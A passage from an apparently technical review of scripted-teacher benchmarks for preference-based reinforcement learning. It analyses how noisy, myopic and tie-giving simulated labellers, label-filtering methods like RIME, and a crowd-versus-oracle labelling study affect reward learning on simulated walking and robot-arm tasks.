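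Stoc's labels barely distinguish the two cases. Stoc would choose the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. A benchmark with 2,000 labels would be unlikely to include either. The theoretical advantage of noise matters in practice only for differences of a few points.

Longer clips recover much of the information missing from Oracle's answers. Suppose one 50-step clip earns 1 point on ten steps and nothing on the rest, and another earns 0.25 on every step. The totals are 10 and 12.5, so the label shows that a reward of 0.25 is worth more than a fifth of a reward of 1. Enough such comparisons can determine the relative sizes of rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons determine the reward up to its scale in some environments, but little more than the order of the individual rewards in others. B-Pref's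 dense rewards and long clips should put it closer to the first kind of environment.

### Mistake, Equal and Skip

The Mistake teacher picks the better clip 90% of the time, however large its lead. A logistic curve approaches 100% as the lead grows, so it cannot level off at 90%. Suppose clip A is better than B, and B is better than C. To predict 90% for both pairs, the learner has to give A a lead of 2.2 over B and B a lead of 2.2 over C. A then leads C by 4.4, so the model predicts 98.8% instead of the true 90%. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise predicts 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 96% for A over C.

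These predictions are wrong, but they rank the clips correctly. The task reward still gives the more likely label for every pair, because the flips are random and affect fewer than half the labels. However, the learner has a limited number of labels. If it has 500, about 50 will be wrong, and a neural network can fit many of them as if they were right. A flipped label on an obvious pair has a strong effect on training, because the loss grows roughly in proportion to how much higher the model scored the better clip.

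Christiano and colleagues' learner allows for a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. Raising that to 20% would include Mistake in the family of teachers the learner can model, again as a limit.

Equal has a similar problem with small leads. If the threshold is 1.5, A leads B by 1, and B leads C by 1, the teacher calls both pairs ties but prefers A to C, because A leads C by 2. No reward can make A equal to B and B equal to C and still put A above C. The best compromise predicts a 68% chance that A is preferred to B, 68% that B is preferred to C, and 82% that A is preferred to C, which is again the right order. The ties also keep the fitted reward finite, because widening the gap within a tied pair increases the loss. Equal's labels give some idea of how large a difference is, so in this respect it resembles a noisy teacher more than Oracle does.

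Skip does not change how the teacher judges the remaining pairs. It removes pairs based on the clips' rewards, before choosing a winner, so the reward that best explains the remaining labels stays the same. The learner loses information about how poor clips compare with each other, but it can still learn that they are worse than a good clip, because the rule keeps any pair with at least one clip above the threshold.

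### Myopic: weights that depend on position

Under Myopic, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip have 52% of the total weight. The first step has a weight of about 0.006, compared with 1 for the last.

A reward that depends only on state and action cannot reproduce this, because the same state and action may come first in one clip and last in another. To match the teacher, the reward model would have to give the pair a value about 175 times larger when it comes last than when it comes first.

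For example, suppose action $x$ earns 1 point and action $y$ earns nothing, and the teacher compares "$x$ then $y$" with "$y$ then $x$". Any per-step reward gives the two clips equal totals, so the learner predicts 50% regardless of what it has learned. The Myopic teacher scores them 0.9 and 1 and always picks the second. The learner's loss on this pair therefore stays at about 0.69, the same as for a coin flip.

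Even so, the learner may recover something close to the task reward, because of how the algorithm cuts the clips. It starts them at random points in an episode, so a given step is about equally likely to land in any of the 50 positions. Its average weight is then about 0.2, the same as for every other step. The teacher's score can be split accordingly:

$$R_\gamma(\sigma)=0.2\,R(\sigma)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}(\gamma^{H-t}-0.2)\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

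The first term is a scaled-down version of the plain sum, which the learner can represent. The second term is close to zero if the reward hardly changes during the clip. A robot that walks steadily and earns 0.9 points per step beats one that walks steadily and earns 0.8 under either rule.

The second term can be large if the reward rises or falls during a clip. If the reward climbs evenly from 0 to 1, as might happen when a robot gets to its feet, the clip's total is 25, but Myopic ranks it above a clip with a steady reward of 0.8, whose total is 40. If the reward instead falls evenly from 1 to 0, the total is still 25, but Myopic ranks the clip below one with a steady reward of 0.2, whose total is 10.

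Random starting points should cancel part of this effect, because the same states appear in clips that end well and in clips that end badly. The cancellation is weaker near the start and end of an episode. The first step of an episode can only be the first step of a clip, so it always has a weight of 0.006, and the last step always has a weight of 1. In a 1,000-step episode, roughly the first and last 49 steps have uneven weights, about a tenth of the total. Myopic therefore departs from the learner's assumption, but probably only mildly on tasks with steady rewards.

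A learner with a richer model could represent the Myopic teacher exactly. The model in *Preference Transformer* multiplies each step's reward by an importance weight that can depend on the whole clip, and the reward can also depend on earlier steps. Weights proportional to $0.9^{H-t}$ reproduce Myopic. Setting all the weights to 1 and ignoring the history gives the standard model, so the richer model can represent both teachers.

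### Noise and misspecification

Noise is randomness in the labels, and misspecification is a pattern in the labels that the learner's model cannot produce. On the walking tasks, the Stoc teacher adds only noise. The Myopic teacher has no randomness, only misspecification. The Mistake teacher is mostly noise, but its label probabilities do not follow the curve the learner assumes. More labels average out noise, but when the model is misspecified, they only make the learner more certain of whatever answer that model leads to.

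Theoretical results are mixed on how much a wrong model of a person can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward if an adversary chooses the model errors. It also identifies assumptions, which it describes as reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The second result offers some reassurance about mild departures like Myopic, but only where its assumptions hold.

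*Human irrationality* (2021) tests learners that infer rewards from simulated people's behaviour rather than their comparisons. On small random problems and a driving task, one learner knew which irrationality the simulated person had, and another always assumed Boltzmann rationality, the kind of noisy rationality that Bradley–Terry describes. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a bigger one is too far ahead to notice, and the learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards must be nearly equal. This person fails to look ahead, whereas B-Pref's Myopic teacher forgets the start of a clip, so the size of the damage may differ for that teacher.

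Errors can also cause misspecification, rather than just noise, when they depend on the clips. One of Li and colleagues' teachers starts from the true reward, as B-Pref's do, but flips the labels of the pairs that the reward model scores as closest. If these are 10% of all pairs, the overall error rate is the same as Mistake's, and only the placement of the errors differs. But the teacher is always wrong on the pairs it selects, so the more likely label for them is no longer the right one, and the task reward no longer gives the best fit.

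Some tests combine the two. The tests of *STAIR* (2025), a method that asks about clips from the same stage of a task, include an "inconsistent" teacher that draws each label from either a Myopic teacher with $\gamma=0.9$ or a Mistake teacher with a 20% error rate. A method that scores well with this teacher has handled a harder mixture, but a drop in its score would not show which component caused it.

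### What a matched test measures

When two algorithms learn from the same well-matched teacher, neither can score higher by having a better model of how the teacher judges. Their scores may differ because one explores better, since an agent has to produce good behaviour before anyone can prefer it, or because they choose different pairs to label. Algorithms differ too in how much they learn from each label and how well they optimise the learned reward. With the noisy teachers, scores also depend on how well an algorithm tolerates wrong labels.

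B-Pref can detect how the choice and timing of questions affect learning. On Quadruped-walk, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE did better with questions about pairs on which its reward models were uncertain than with randomly chosen pairs. Choosing pairs for variety gave no improvement over random choice and slowed the procedure down. They also tried shifting questions toward the start or end of training while keeping the total the same, and found no big gain on most tasks.

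*Residual Reward Models* uses a scripted teacher to test data efficiency. Its method adds a learned correction to a rough reward that the designer supplies in advance. When the researchers cut the number of labels per session from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the new method stayed at 85% or above with two of its three kinds of rough reward. Because the teacher is consistent, this is a clean comparison of how well each algorithm learns from few labels.

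In all these tests, every label is a function of the same per-step reward, with some randomness or reweighting added. This remains true when researchers vary the simulated people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, each simulated user has its own weights over features of the behaviour, but the user's label still depends on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold.

The defence of this design is that a controlled test should isolate one difficulty at a time. Lee and colleagues change one property of the oracle teacher per setting because this "allows us to isolate the individual effects". If an algorithm fails with a teacher that matches its assumptions, the researcher can rule out a wrong model of the teacher and look for the fault in exploration or optimisation. With human labels, any of these could be the cause. A method that cannot learn from perfect labels is also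 unlikely to learn from worse ones.

The defence holds for diagnosing failures and for comparing algorithms on the properties that the test varies, but not for assessing the assumption that the test never varies. A learner with a more realistic model of human judgement has little to gain against the oracle teacher, because the simpler learner already has the right model of that teacher. The benchmark could therefore rank the two learners in the wrong order for use with people. Kim and colleagues warn in *Preference Transformer* that evaluation on scripted teachers "can generate misleading information".

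A benchmark that isolates one difficulty at a time also needs to cover each important difficulty. Of B-Pref's five irrational teachers, only Myopic changes how a clip's score depends on its steps, and random starting points probably reduce the effect of that change. A scripted teacher with access to the task reward could just as easily score clips by another rule, such as regret, without losing speed, repeatability or control over noise.

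## How scores change when the scripted teacher errs

Wrong labels lower B-Pref scores the most. Lee and colleagues tuned PEBBLE and PrefPPO separately for each task, then trained both with each of the six teachers, ten runs per combination. They report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The score is the normalised return on the walking tasks and the success rate on the robot-arm tasks.

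PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, which never name the wrong winner, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes do. On Quadruped-walk, Equal and Skip produced better agents than Oracle.

B-Pref gives these results only as plots. Cheng and colleagues later tabulated PEBBLE's results with most of the same teachers, averaged over five runs. In the table below, walking scores are episode returns (maximum 1,000) and robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent. Hammer, in which the arm drives a screw into a wall, is not a B-Pref task. The Mistake column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.

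| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 | 749 ± 123 |
| Quadruped-walk | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 | 292 ± 166 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 93 ± 11 |
| Hammer | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 | 48 ± 40 | 37 ± 41 |

Flipping one label in ten more than halved the Quadruped-walk score. The myopic teacher lowered the score by 13% on Walker-walk and didn't lower it on the other tasks, which fits the expectation that this teacher departs only mildly from the learner's assumption when rewards are steady. On Hammer, the standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so five runs give little evidence about which teacher is better.

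### How ties can beat correct answers

An oracle label ranks two clips without indicating how far apart they are, whereas a tie marks the gap as small. Let $d$ be the reward model's predicted return for clip 1 minus its predicted return for clip 2, and let $\Lambda$ be the logistic function. When a label names clip 1 the winner, the gradient of the loss pushes $d$ up with strength $1-\Lambda(d)$, which is 0.5 at $d=0$ and 0.12 at $d=2$. A tie pushes $d$ toward zero with strength $|\Lambda(d)-0.5|$, which is 0 at $d=0$ and 0.38 at $d=2$. Ties therefore keep the reward model from predicting large differences between clips that are nearly equal.

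Ties matter most when the algorithm queries uncertain pairs, because these produce the most ties. Lee and colleagues suggest that querying uncertain pairs still worked best on Quadruped-walk because those pairs are very informative for the reward model.

Skip may also help because the reward model never trains on pairs of poor clips. Lee and colleagues did not test either explanation. In the tables from Cheng and colleagues, the advantage also appears on Quadruped-walk for their own algorithm, RIME, but not for MRN, which tunes the reward model to improve the agent's value estimates. MRN scored 683 with Oracle, 667 with Equal and 653 with Skip, and all of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

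### Why random flips are costly

When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label changes it more than a correct one does. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) compares the gradients from the two labels for the same pair. If the model gives the truly better clip a lead of $d$, the wrong label's gradient is $e^d$ times as large as the correct label's. This factor is about 7 at a lead of 2 and 148 at a lead of 5, so flipped labels do the most harm on obvious pairs.

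More labels can average out the errors, but the number needed rises steeply with the error rate. A researcher who asks the Mistake teacher about one pair repeatedly and takes the majority answer needs 3 answers to be right about 95% of the time at a 10% error rate, 7 at 20%, about 15 at 30% and about 65 at 40%. A preference learner rarely asks about the same pair twice, so it has to pool labels from similar clips, and a run on Walker-walk may have only 500 labels to cover all of the agent's behavior.

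Label errors do much less harm when the label set is large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a trend across model sizes held when Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. The noise was also milder than the Mistake teacher's, because Bradley–Terry errors fall mainly on pairs with similar rewards.

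Errors can also compound during training, because a poor reward model trains a poor policy, which then supplies the next clips for labelling. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by at most $\delta$ per step on average, the agent's estimate of long-term value can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. At B-Pref's value of 0.99, this worst case is 100 times the error per step.

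Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing as a remedy. It replaces each label of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05, so the learner never treats an answer as certain. On Walker-walk with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, the gains were marginal. They took the idea from the 2017 learner of Christiano and colleagues, which allows for a 10% chance of a random answer, but the two adjustments affect the loss differently. Suppose the model scores the better clip 10 higher than the other, but the label is wrong. The ordinary loss is 10, and label smoothing lowers it only to 9.5. The 2017 learner's loss can never exceed 3, so a wrong label on an obvious pair has almost no effect on training.

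Results from Cheng and colleagues partly support this explanation. At a 30% error rate, label smoothing again did little. The mean absolute error, a loss with an upper limit, raised PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press from 22% to 71% but made almost no difference on Walker-walk.

### RIME: filtering out suspect labels

RIME, the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE, relies on a finding from supervised learning that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the partly trained model gives a label a very low probability, the label is therefore probably wrong. Each time it updates the reward model, RIME sorts the labels by loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives each label.

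1. If the loss is below a lower threshold, the algorithm trusts the label and trains on it.
2. If the loss is above 6.9, meaning that the model gives the label less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the algorithm reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
3. If the loss is in between, the algorithm leaves the label out of that update.

The lower threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta_t\,s.$$

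Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms approximate the minimum loss of a flipped label when every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. In that case, the model gives each right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and each wrong answer a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A flipped label therefore has a loss of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$, which is close to $-\ln\rho+\rho/2$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, this minimum is 2.35, far above the loss of any correct label. If $\rho$ is 0.69, the minimum is also 0.69, which leaves no gap between flipped and correct labels. The filter therefore works only on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with some confidence. The last term makes the filter more lenient early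 on, when new behaviour raises the loss of correct labels too.

RIME also changes how training starts. During PEBBLE's label-free exploration, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so that the model and the agent's value estimates carry over when labelling begins. Cheng and colleagues introduced this "warm start" because PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply at that transition, especially with noisy labels.

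Each cell of the next table gives PEBBLE's score and then RIME's under the Mistake teacher. Scores are averages over five runs unless the original used a different number. The first three columns have the same label budget, and the last has a larger one.

| Task (labels) | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 30% flipped, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (500) | 749 / 909 | 490 / 806 | 230 / 493 | 431 / 741 (1,000) |
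| Quadruped-walk (2,000) | 292 / 484 | 171 / 400 | 125 / 117 | 165 / 301 (4,000) |
| Button Press (10,000) | 93 / 100 | 22 / 92 | 18 / 39 | 22 / 80 (20,000) |
| Hammer (20,000) | 37 / 47 | 20 / 41 | 16 / 2 | 9 / 59 (80,000) |

RIME's advantage is largest when 20% of labels are flipped. At 30% with the smaller budget, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk or Hammer, and it needed two to four times as many labels to do better. Extra labels help little at higher rates. On Walker-walk with 40% flipped, increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised RIME's return only from 498 to 555. At 50%, where labels carry no information, its return was still 217 with 10,000 labels, so its return of 164 at 45% with 1,000 labels may not reflect any learning from the labels.

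RIME also outscored PEBBLE with the oracle teacher, which makes no errors, by 959 to 877 on Walker-walk, so part of RIME's gain comes from something other than handling errors. When 30% of labels were flipped, a simpler filter that drops up to 30% of the labels with the largest losses came close to RIME on two of four tasks. It reached 74% on Button Press, compared with RIME's 80%, and 295 on Quadruped-walk, compared with 301.

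The choice of teacher can also reverse a ranking. On Walker-walk, MRN beat PEBBLE 914 to 877 with the oracle teacher, but PEBBLE led 692 to 537 when scores were averaged over five rates of random label flips. In the same test, PEBBLE also beat SURF and RUNE, two other methods designed to need fewer labels, on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes algorithms depend too heavily on label quality.

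### Later methods

*TREND* trains three reward models at once. Each model picks out the labels with small losses for another model to train on, so that a model does not reinforce its own mistakes. With 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, while the three-model method reached a success rate of about 40%. Li and colleagues point out that their method also uses demonstrations of the task, which PEBBLE does not have. Another test used labels from the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, 36.4% of which were wrong.

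Rajaram and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with a method called SARA, which splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected clips and trains a network to tell the sets apart. The agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour and the preferred set as a whole, so a few misplaced clips have little influence. They tested SARA on fixed datasets with human labels, flipping a further 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that marked one clip as better.

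On one dataset for a one-legged hopper, SARA's normalised score was 85 with no added label flips, 83 at 20% and 66 at 40%. Preference Transformer scored 74, 50 and 59 at the same rates, but 86 at 10%, which suggests that these scores vary a lot between runs. Across six datasets and four flip rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. The original human labels already contain any errors people made, so 0% means only that no errors were added.

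*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also uses human-labelled data and randomly flips preference labels in a separate test on four tasks with a four-legged robot. As the flip rate approached 50%, every method's performance dropped and the proposed method's lead shrank.

Li and colleagues tested whether RIME is also robust to errors that are not random, using the clip-dependent errors described earlier. On walking and running tasks, RIME scored lower under these errors than under random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons with 10% of labels wrong, 11 of 24 with 20% wrong, and 18 of 24 with 30% wrong. On Cheetah-run with 40% of labels wrong, it scored 309 with random flips and 2 when the errors fell on the pairs that the reward model scored as closest.

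Methods with no filter often did as well or better. RIME was not the best of the four algorithms in 94% of the settings on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker-walk and 56% on Quadruped-walk. These results call for some caution, because the spread between the five runs is large and Li and colleagues tuned one of the noise types separately for each task and error rate. Their RIME runs scored only 363 on Walker-walk with 30% random flips and 1,000 labels, while Cheng and colleagues had reported 741.

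### Do people err like a coin?

The Mistake teacher's errors are easy to study because they are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones, are independent of one another, and favour no particular kind of behaviour. Some human errors, such as hitting the wrong key or clicking at random to finish quickly, also have these properties, but others do not.

In their one test with people, Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of a simulated hopper, knowing only that the goal was a backflip. The researchers mixed clips from RIME and PEBBLE so that the students could not tell which algorithm they were labelling. About 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

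Random errors by the students would not easily explain this result. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, RIME failed on Cheetah-run with 1,000 labels or more. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the students' disagreements did less damage than random ones. The disagreements may have been mostly about close pairs, or the students may have seen something in the clips that the hand-written reward missed.

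Experiments with vision-language models give clearer evidence that error rates alone predict little. Li and colleagues used a small model to label pairs of images from a pole-balancing task. It mislabeled 45.8% of pairs, mostly those with similar images, and the agent scored −201, where zero is best. With random flips at the same rate, the agent scored −2,237. A larger model mislabeled only 7% of pairs, but in a single run the agent scored −158, compared with −22 for random flips at the same rate. Structured errors can be easier or harder to learn from than random ones, depending on which pairs are mislabeled.

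The majority-vote calculation above works only if labellers make errors independently. If they share a habit, asking more of them repeats the error. Suppose people always mark down a fast gait because it looks unstable. The reward model can learn this habit as easily as it learns the task, so the mistaken labels soon have small losses and a filter like RIME's keeps them. The filter may even reject the answers of a labeller who judges the fast gait correctly.

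Human labels on two datasets for a simulated hand that turns a pen may contain errors of this kind. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that the labels contradict the task reward in 60% of pairs on one dataset and 55% on the other, and attributes its method's limited performance there to noisy labels. Randomly flipping correct answers can't explain a true rate above 50%, since even guessing would contradict the reward only half the time. Rajaram and colleagues report that human-labelled datasets of this type have between 100 and 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, so chance could explain the 60% rate, but with 500 pairs it could not. The other explanation is that people judged by a standard other than the task reward, in which case calling their labels noise assumes that the reward is right.

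A gain when labels are flipped at random is good evidence that a method will tolerate careless labellers, if it has enough labels. It is much less informative about labellers who are consistently wrong, or who consistently want something the task reward leaves out. Cheng and colleagues argue that success with several simulated teachers makes success with people more likely, but they also call for noise models closer to human preferences. Li and colleagues propose giving less weight to pairs on which errors are likely, which requires knowing in advance what kind of errors the teacher makes. They leave it to future user studies to show how often people make such errors.

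## Human and scripted labels during online training

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple compared labels from the oracle teacher with labels from a crowd of people. They used the same learning algorithm with each source of labels to train the two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite to stand, walk and run. The algorithm was PEBBLE with an extra training objective that helps the reward model represent how the environment changes from one step to the next.

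### How the crowd and the program labelled

Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. It spent the first 10,000 without a teacher, moving at random and then exploring. Ten labelling rounds followed, 20,000 steps apart, with the last at step 190,000. In each round, the algorithm picked pairs on which its reward models disagreed and trained on 100 new labels, for a total of 1,000 per run.

For the human arm, the researchers sent 200 pairs of clips per round to the crowd, and 50 people judged each pair. The participants read a description of the task, watched the two clips side by side and chose one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or cannot tell. The majority answer became the label, unless it was "cannot tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair. They never discarded more than 27 of the 200 pairs, so there were always enough left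 to draw 100. In the scripted arm, the oracle teacher labelled every pair.

In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements, roughly the number needed to label a single set of 200 pairs per task and round. The researchers then drew ten different samples of 100 pairs from each set of 200 and averaged scores over ten runs. The human-taught runs on a task therefore seem to share one pool of labels, so the spread between them doesn't include any variation that a second group of people would have added.

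The score is a normalised return, calculated a little differently from B-Pref's. At each step $t$ the researchers divided the task reward of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the task reward, and then averaged the ratios over a period of $T$ steps:

$$\text{NR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{r_t^{\text{learned}}}{r_t^{\text{task}}}.$$

An agent can score well on this measure by learning quickly as well as by ending up good at the task.

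### Before and after the last labels

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | human | 0.59 (0.12) | 0.56 (0.14) | 0.40 (0.18) |
| | scripted | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.54 (0.28) | 0.42 (0.27) |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | human | 0.61 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.03) |
| | scripted | 0.96 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.60 (0.05) |

The numbers in brackets are spreads. Up to the last labelling round, the agents trained by the two teachers were nearly equal in quality, differing by 0.01 or 0.02. Afterwards, the agents trained on scripted labels did better on every task. The gap was small for running and very large for standing, where the agent trained on scripted labels came close to the one trained on the task reward and the human-taught agent hardly improved.

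The timing of the split helps explain it. Labelling ends at step 190,000, and the agent trains against a fixed reward model for the remaining 310,000 steps (62% of training). While labelling continues, a teacher can mark down behaviour that exploits a mistake in the reward model. After that, the agent can keep exploiting any mistake that remains.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned from the crowd generalised less well to unseen behaviour close to the target. The crowd's late labels may have been worse, or its reward models may have been weaker for some time while regular new labels compensated. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but a run with labelling rounds spread over all 500,000 steps would help.

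### Different labels on identical pairs

After the first round, each agent's behaviour depends on its own labels, so the two teachers no longer see the same clips. The first round avoids this problem because no agent had yet received feedback, so the crowd could label one set of clips three times, once for each task. The researchers removed the 27 pairs that people could not judge, had the oracle teacher label the rest, trained a reward model on each set of labels and trained each agent for another 20,000 steps.

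| Task | Normalised return, human labels | Normalised return, scripted labels | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Human labels did better on all three tasks at first, but neither human nor scripted labels lead in the averages up to step 190,000. The scores near 1 for running probably mean little, because running is the hardest of the three tasks and an agent trained on the task reward will also have made little progress on it after 30,000 steps.

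The crowd's majority label matched the oracle teacher's on 58% to 75% of the pairs. Running had the lowest agreement and the smallest difference in return. Metcalf and colleagues concluded from this that the two label sources can produce similar agents without agreeing closely.

Label agreement is a blunt measure here, however, because it counts a tie as a mismatch. The oracle teacher never gave a tie in this round, so every tie from the crowd lowered the figure. If the crowd called 20% of the running pairs ties, for example, agreement of 0.58 would mean that the crowd and the oracle picked the same winner in about 73% of the remaining pairs. A tie trains the reward model to bring its scores for two clips closer together, while a contradicting label trains it to reverse their order, so the two kinds of mismatch shouldn't count the same. The crowd also shouldn't be treated as a Mistake teacher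 with an error rate of 25% to 42%, because random errors at those rates ruin most PEBBLE runs, and here the crowd's labels trained better agents than the oracle's did.

### Why people might be better teachers early on

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to people's weaker preferences. They measured the strength of a preference by how far the votes on a pair were from an even split. If $x$ holds the shares of votes for the two clips, the score is

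$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x\rVert-1}{\sqrt{2}-1},$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everybody agrees. (The printed formula multiplies by $\sqrt{2}-1$ instead of dividing, which would make the highest possible score 0.17.) In the first round, the crowd's score was below 0.4 for most pairs, which corresponds to a split closer than about 80 to 20. The oracle teacher's labels always score 1.

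The reward model received only the majority label, though, not the vote shares, so a vote of 26 to 24 had the same label as a unanimous one. The labels reflected weak preferences only when they produced ties.

Ties plausibly help at this stage. Suppose an untrained walker lies on the ground and twitches in both clips, earning 1.2 points in one and 1.1 in the other. The oracle teacher prefers the first clip, so the learner raises the reward of whatever distinguishes the two, even if it is irrelevant to walking. A person calls the pair a tie, so the learner keeps their rewards close together. In B-Pref, the Equal teacher beat Oracle on Quadruped-walk, which also suggests that ties can help. Metcalf and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, for example by having the scripted teacher label its closest pairs as ties.

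A second experiment used the first-round labels to train separate reward models on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among annotators, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 pairs with the least agreement.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

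Keeping only the pairs that people agreed on eliminated the human labels' advantage on standing and walking. Returns fell to 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.54 and 0.69 for the scripted teacher. Ties score close to zero on the agreement measure, so the high-agreement set should have contained few of them. But the low-agreement set, which should have contained the most ties, did worst on every task. Training the reward model seems to require both clear winners and ties, though the evidence is only suggestive because the sets also differ in the kinds of clips they contain. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the top and bottom sets share 27 pairs, and the true difference between them may be larger than the table shows.

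In this experiment, two of the three agents did worse when trained on human labels filtered for consensus than on randomly selected ones, although filtering seems like an obvious way to improve the labels.

### Why they might be worse later

Agreement among the annotators rose during training. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' κ, which compares how often two annotators give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

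$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average share of annotator pairs who agree about a clip pair, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected if everyone answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Across the three tasks, κ was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. If the four answers had overall shares of 35%, 35%, 20% and 10%, two annotators would agree by chance about 30% of the time, and these κ values would mean they agreed 37% of the time in the first round and 61% in the last.

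People agreed with each other most when the agents they taught began to fall behind. Metcalf and colleagues give two explanations for this that are hard to reconcile. They say that judging became easier, possibly because a pair more often contained one clearly better clip, but also that it became harder for people as behaviour approached the target.

Both can be true if people agree about the differences they can see, and the task reward also counts differences they can't. For example, two 50-step walking clips that earn 0.95 and 0.90 per step total 47.5 and 45, so the oracle teacher always picks the first. To a person, both are decent walks. An agent that learns to tell such clips apart increases its return by about 5%, and gains like this make up the final score.

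People may also agree on a preference that the reward doesn't reflect. In one of the published frames, the human-taught walking agent has both feet off the ground, which makes its gait a run, and Metcalf and colleagues remark that the learned walk and run may be swapped. Their walking instructions came from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where contractors were told to prefer the walker that moved further to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. People who follow that rule will agree with each other and choose a run over a walk. With 50 votes per pair, careless clicking is unlikely to have caused the late gap, but a habit that the voters share would still affect the result.

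The round-by-round data support this explanation for walking, where agreement between crowd and program fell in the last two rounds, at about the time the two agents diverged. The explanation fits standing badly. Standing has by far the largest gap in return, yet its label agreement rose slightly toward the end and people moved steadily from ties to clear preferences. In walking and running, which have smaller gaps, ties were about as common as preferences in the last round. Something other than indecision held the standing agent back, and the study does not identify it.

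### Does the study justify scripted teachers?

Metcalf and colleagues write that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate" methods. In their conclusion, they call the gap late in training especially concerning and warn that findings from scripted teachers may not carry over to people, although they expect the findings to hold until the final feedback round.

That exception is large because papers in this field usually report an agent's performance at the end of training, which is where the two teachers disagree here. A researcher who followed the advice literally would compare methods at step 190,000 and ignore the rest of the curve.

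The study defends using scripted labels to develop methods and test their components, which also depends on rankings. If method A beats method B with scripted labels, it should also beat B with human ones. Metcalf and colleagues criticise earlier work for running human tests only on the newly proposed method, but they too ran a single algorithm. Similar learning curves for one method make it more plausible that rankings carry over, but don't show that they do. Testing this with a second algorithm would require another 280,000 human judgements, which would take 230 to 390 hours at the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that contractors needed in 2017.

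The human labels were also unusually good because they drew on 50 opinions for every pair, more than most projects can collect. With κ near 0.1, a single annotator's early labels would often differ from the majority's. An agent trained on one human vote per pair, as is typical, might therefore fall further short of the scripted-teacher agent than these figures suggest.

The best counterargument is that a scripted teacher can give an upper bound on performance. If precise and consistent labels are the easiest to learn from, a method that fails with them can be dropped before anyone pays for human labels. The late results on all three walker tasks support this, since the agents trained on scripted labels ended up ahead. The first-round results contradict it, and so do some of the earliest experiments in the field.

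### In 2017 the gap depended on the task

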